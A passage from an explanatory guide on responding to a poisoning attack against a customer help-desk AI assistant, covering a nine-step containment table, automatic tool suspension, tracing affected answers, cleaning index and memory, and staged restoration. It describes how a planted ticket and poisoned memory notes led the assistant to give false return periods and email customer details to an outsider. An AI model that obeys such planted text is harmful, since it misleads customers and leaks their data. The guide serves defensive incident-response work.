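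| Step | What software does automatically | What a responsible person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend tools | Cancels the assistant's credentials and blocks outside connections | Whether to take the whole assistant offline |
| 2. Preserve records | Copies the logs, index, memory and settings to separate storage | Who may read the copies |
| 3. Find affected answers | Lists every answer that used the ticket | Which answers were false or harmful |
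| 4. Remove the passage | Hides the ticket from searches | What to delete permanently |
| 5. Replace credentials | Keeps the old ones cancelled | Which others were exposed, and when to issue new ones |
| 6. Undo actions | Holds actions that have not yet run | Which payments to reverse and which promises to keep |
| 7. Inform those affected | Prepares a list of customers | What to tell them and the authorities |
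| 8. Retest | Reruns the attack and a set of ordinary tickets | Whether the results are good enough |
| 9. Restore service | Suspends a tool again if the alarm returns | When each tool comes back |

The order largely follows *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which recommends cutting off credentials and outside connections first because this works even before anyone knows the cause. Replacing the model would not be enough, since hostile text could remain in the index, memory or settings.

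The first response to an attack has to be automatic because the assistant proposes an action every 43 seconds. It could propose another 21 while a manager took 15 minutes to respond, and about 670 during an eight-hour night. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, said in a talk reported by Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring has to work as fast as the agents do. *AIR* (2026), which describes itself as the first incident response framework for language-model agents, builds containment and recovery into the agent's working loop. The help desk should use ordinary code to control when tools are suspended.

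Automatic suspension also needs limits. If each of 20 false alarms a day stopped all email for ten minutes, customers would lose more than three hours of service daily, and an attacker could trigger further stoppages on purpose. Weak signs of an attack should pause only the conversation in which they appear. Sending customers' details to an unknown address has few innocent explanations, so it justifies suspending email for everyone.

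In the log, the ticket appears in 140 prompts, and 38 of the answers give the false return period. The software had also saved one of these answers for reuse and sent it to another 25 customers. A search of the prompts alone would miss those 25 customers, because the software answered them without a new retrieval. Saved answers therefore need a record of the documents used to produce them.

After hiding the ticket, staff ask the return-period question again in several wordings, in case a second planted ticket has moved up in the search results. They then delete the saved answer, rebuild the index and check the assistant's memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that poisoned notes can contain instructions as well as false facts. A search for the ticket's wording may miss a paraphrased note, but a record of each note's source would reveal it. Without those records, the company may have to restore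 an older copy of the memory and lose six days of genuine notes.

Clearing the conversation does not reverse what the assistant has done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), citing Zheng, makes this point about any change an agent has already written to another system. Staff have to review the logged tool calls and decide what to do about each one. Suppose they find nine late refunds totaling $270. The customers relied on what the company told them, so a manager may reasonably let the refunds stand and send a correction to everyone else who received the false answer.

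Nobody can unsend the email. The four customers need to know which details leaked and how the attacker might use them, for example by posing as the help desk. In the European Union, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The investigation may take longer than that, so the company should choose in advance who will decide whether to notify.

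Staff should wait until the clean-up is finished before replacing the assistant's credentials, which the software cancelled at the start, because any remaining hostile text could expose the new ones too. They should also replace any password or key that appeared in an affected prompt or that the assistant could have read. Fogel recommends short-lived credentials, which limit how long a stolen one is useful.

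Before restoring service, staff replace the general email tool with one that can write only to the customer who opened the ticket. They then test the assistant with the original attack, reworded versions of it and ordinary tickets. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends returning network and messaging access in steps. Staff can first restore answers drawn only from staff documents, because these need no tools, then replies to customers, and finally refunds. If the assistant damaged any records, staff will need a backup that its credentials could never change or delete.
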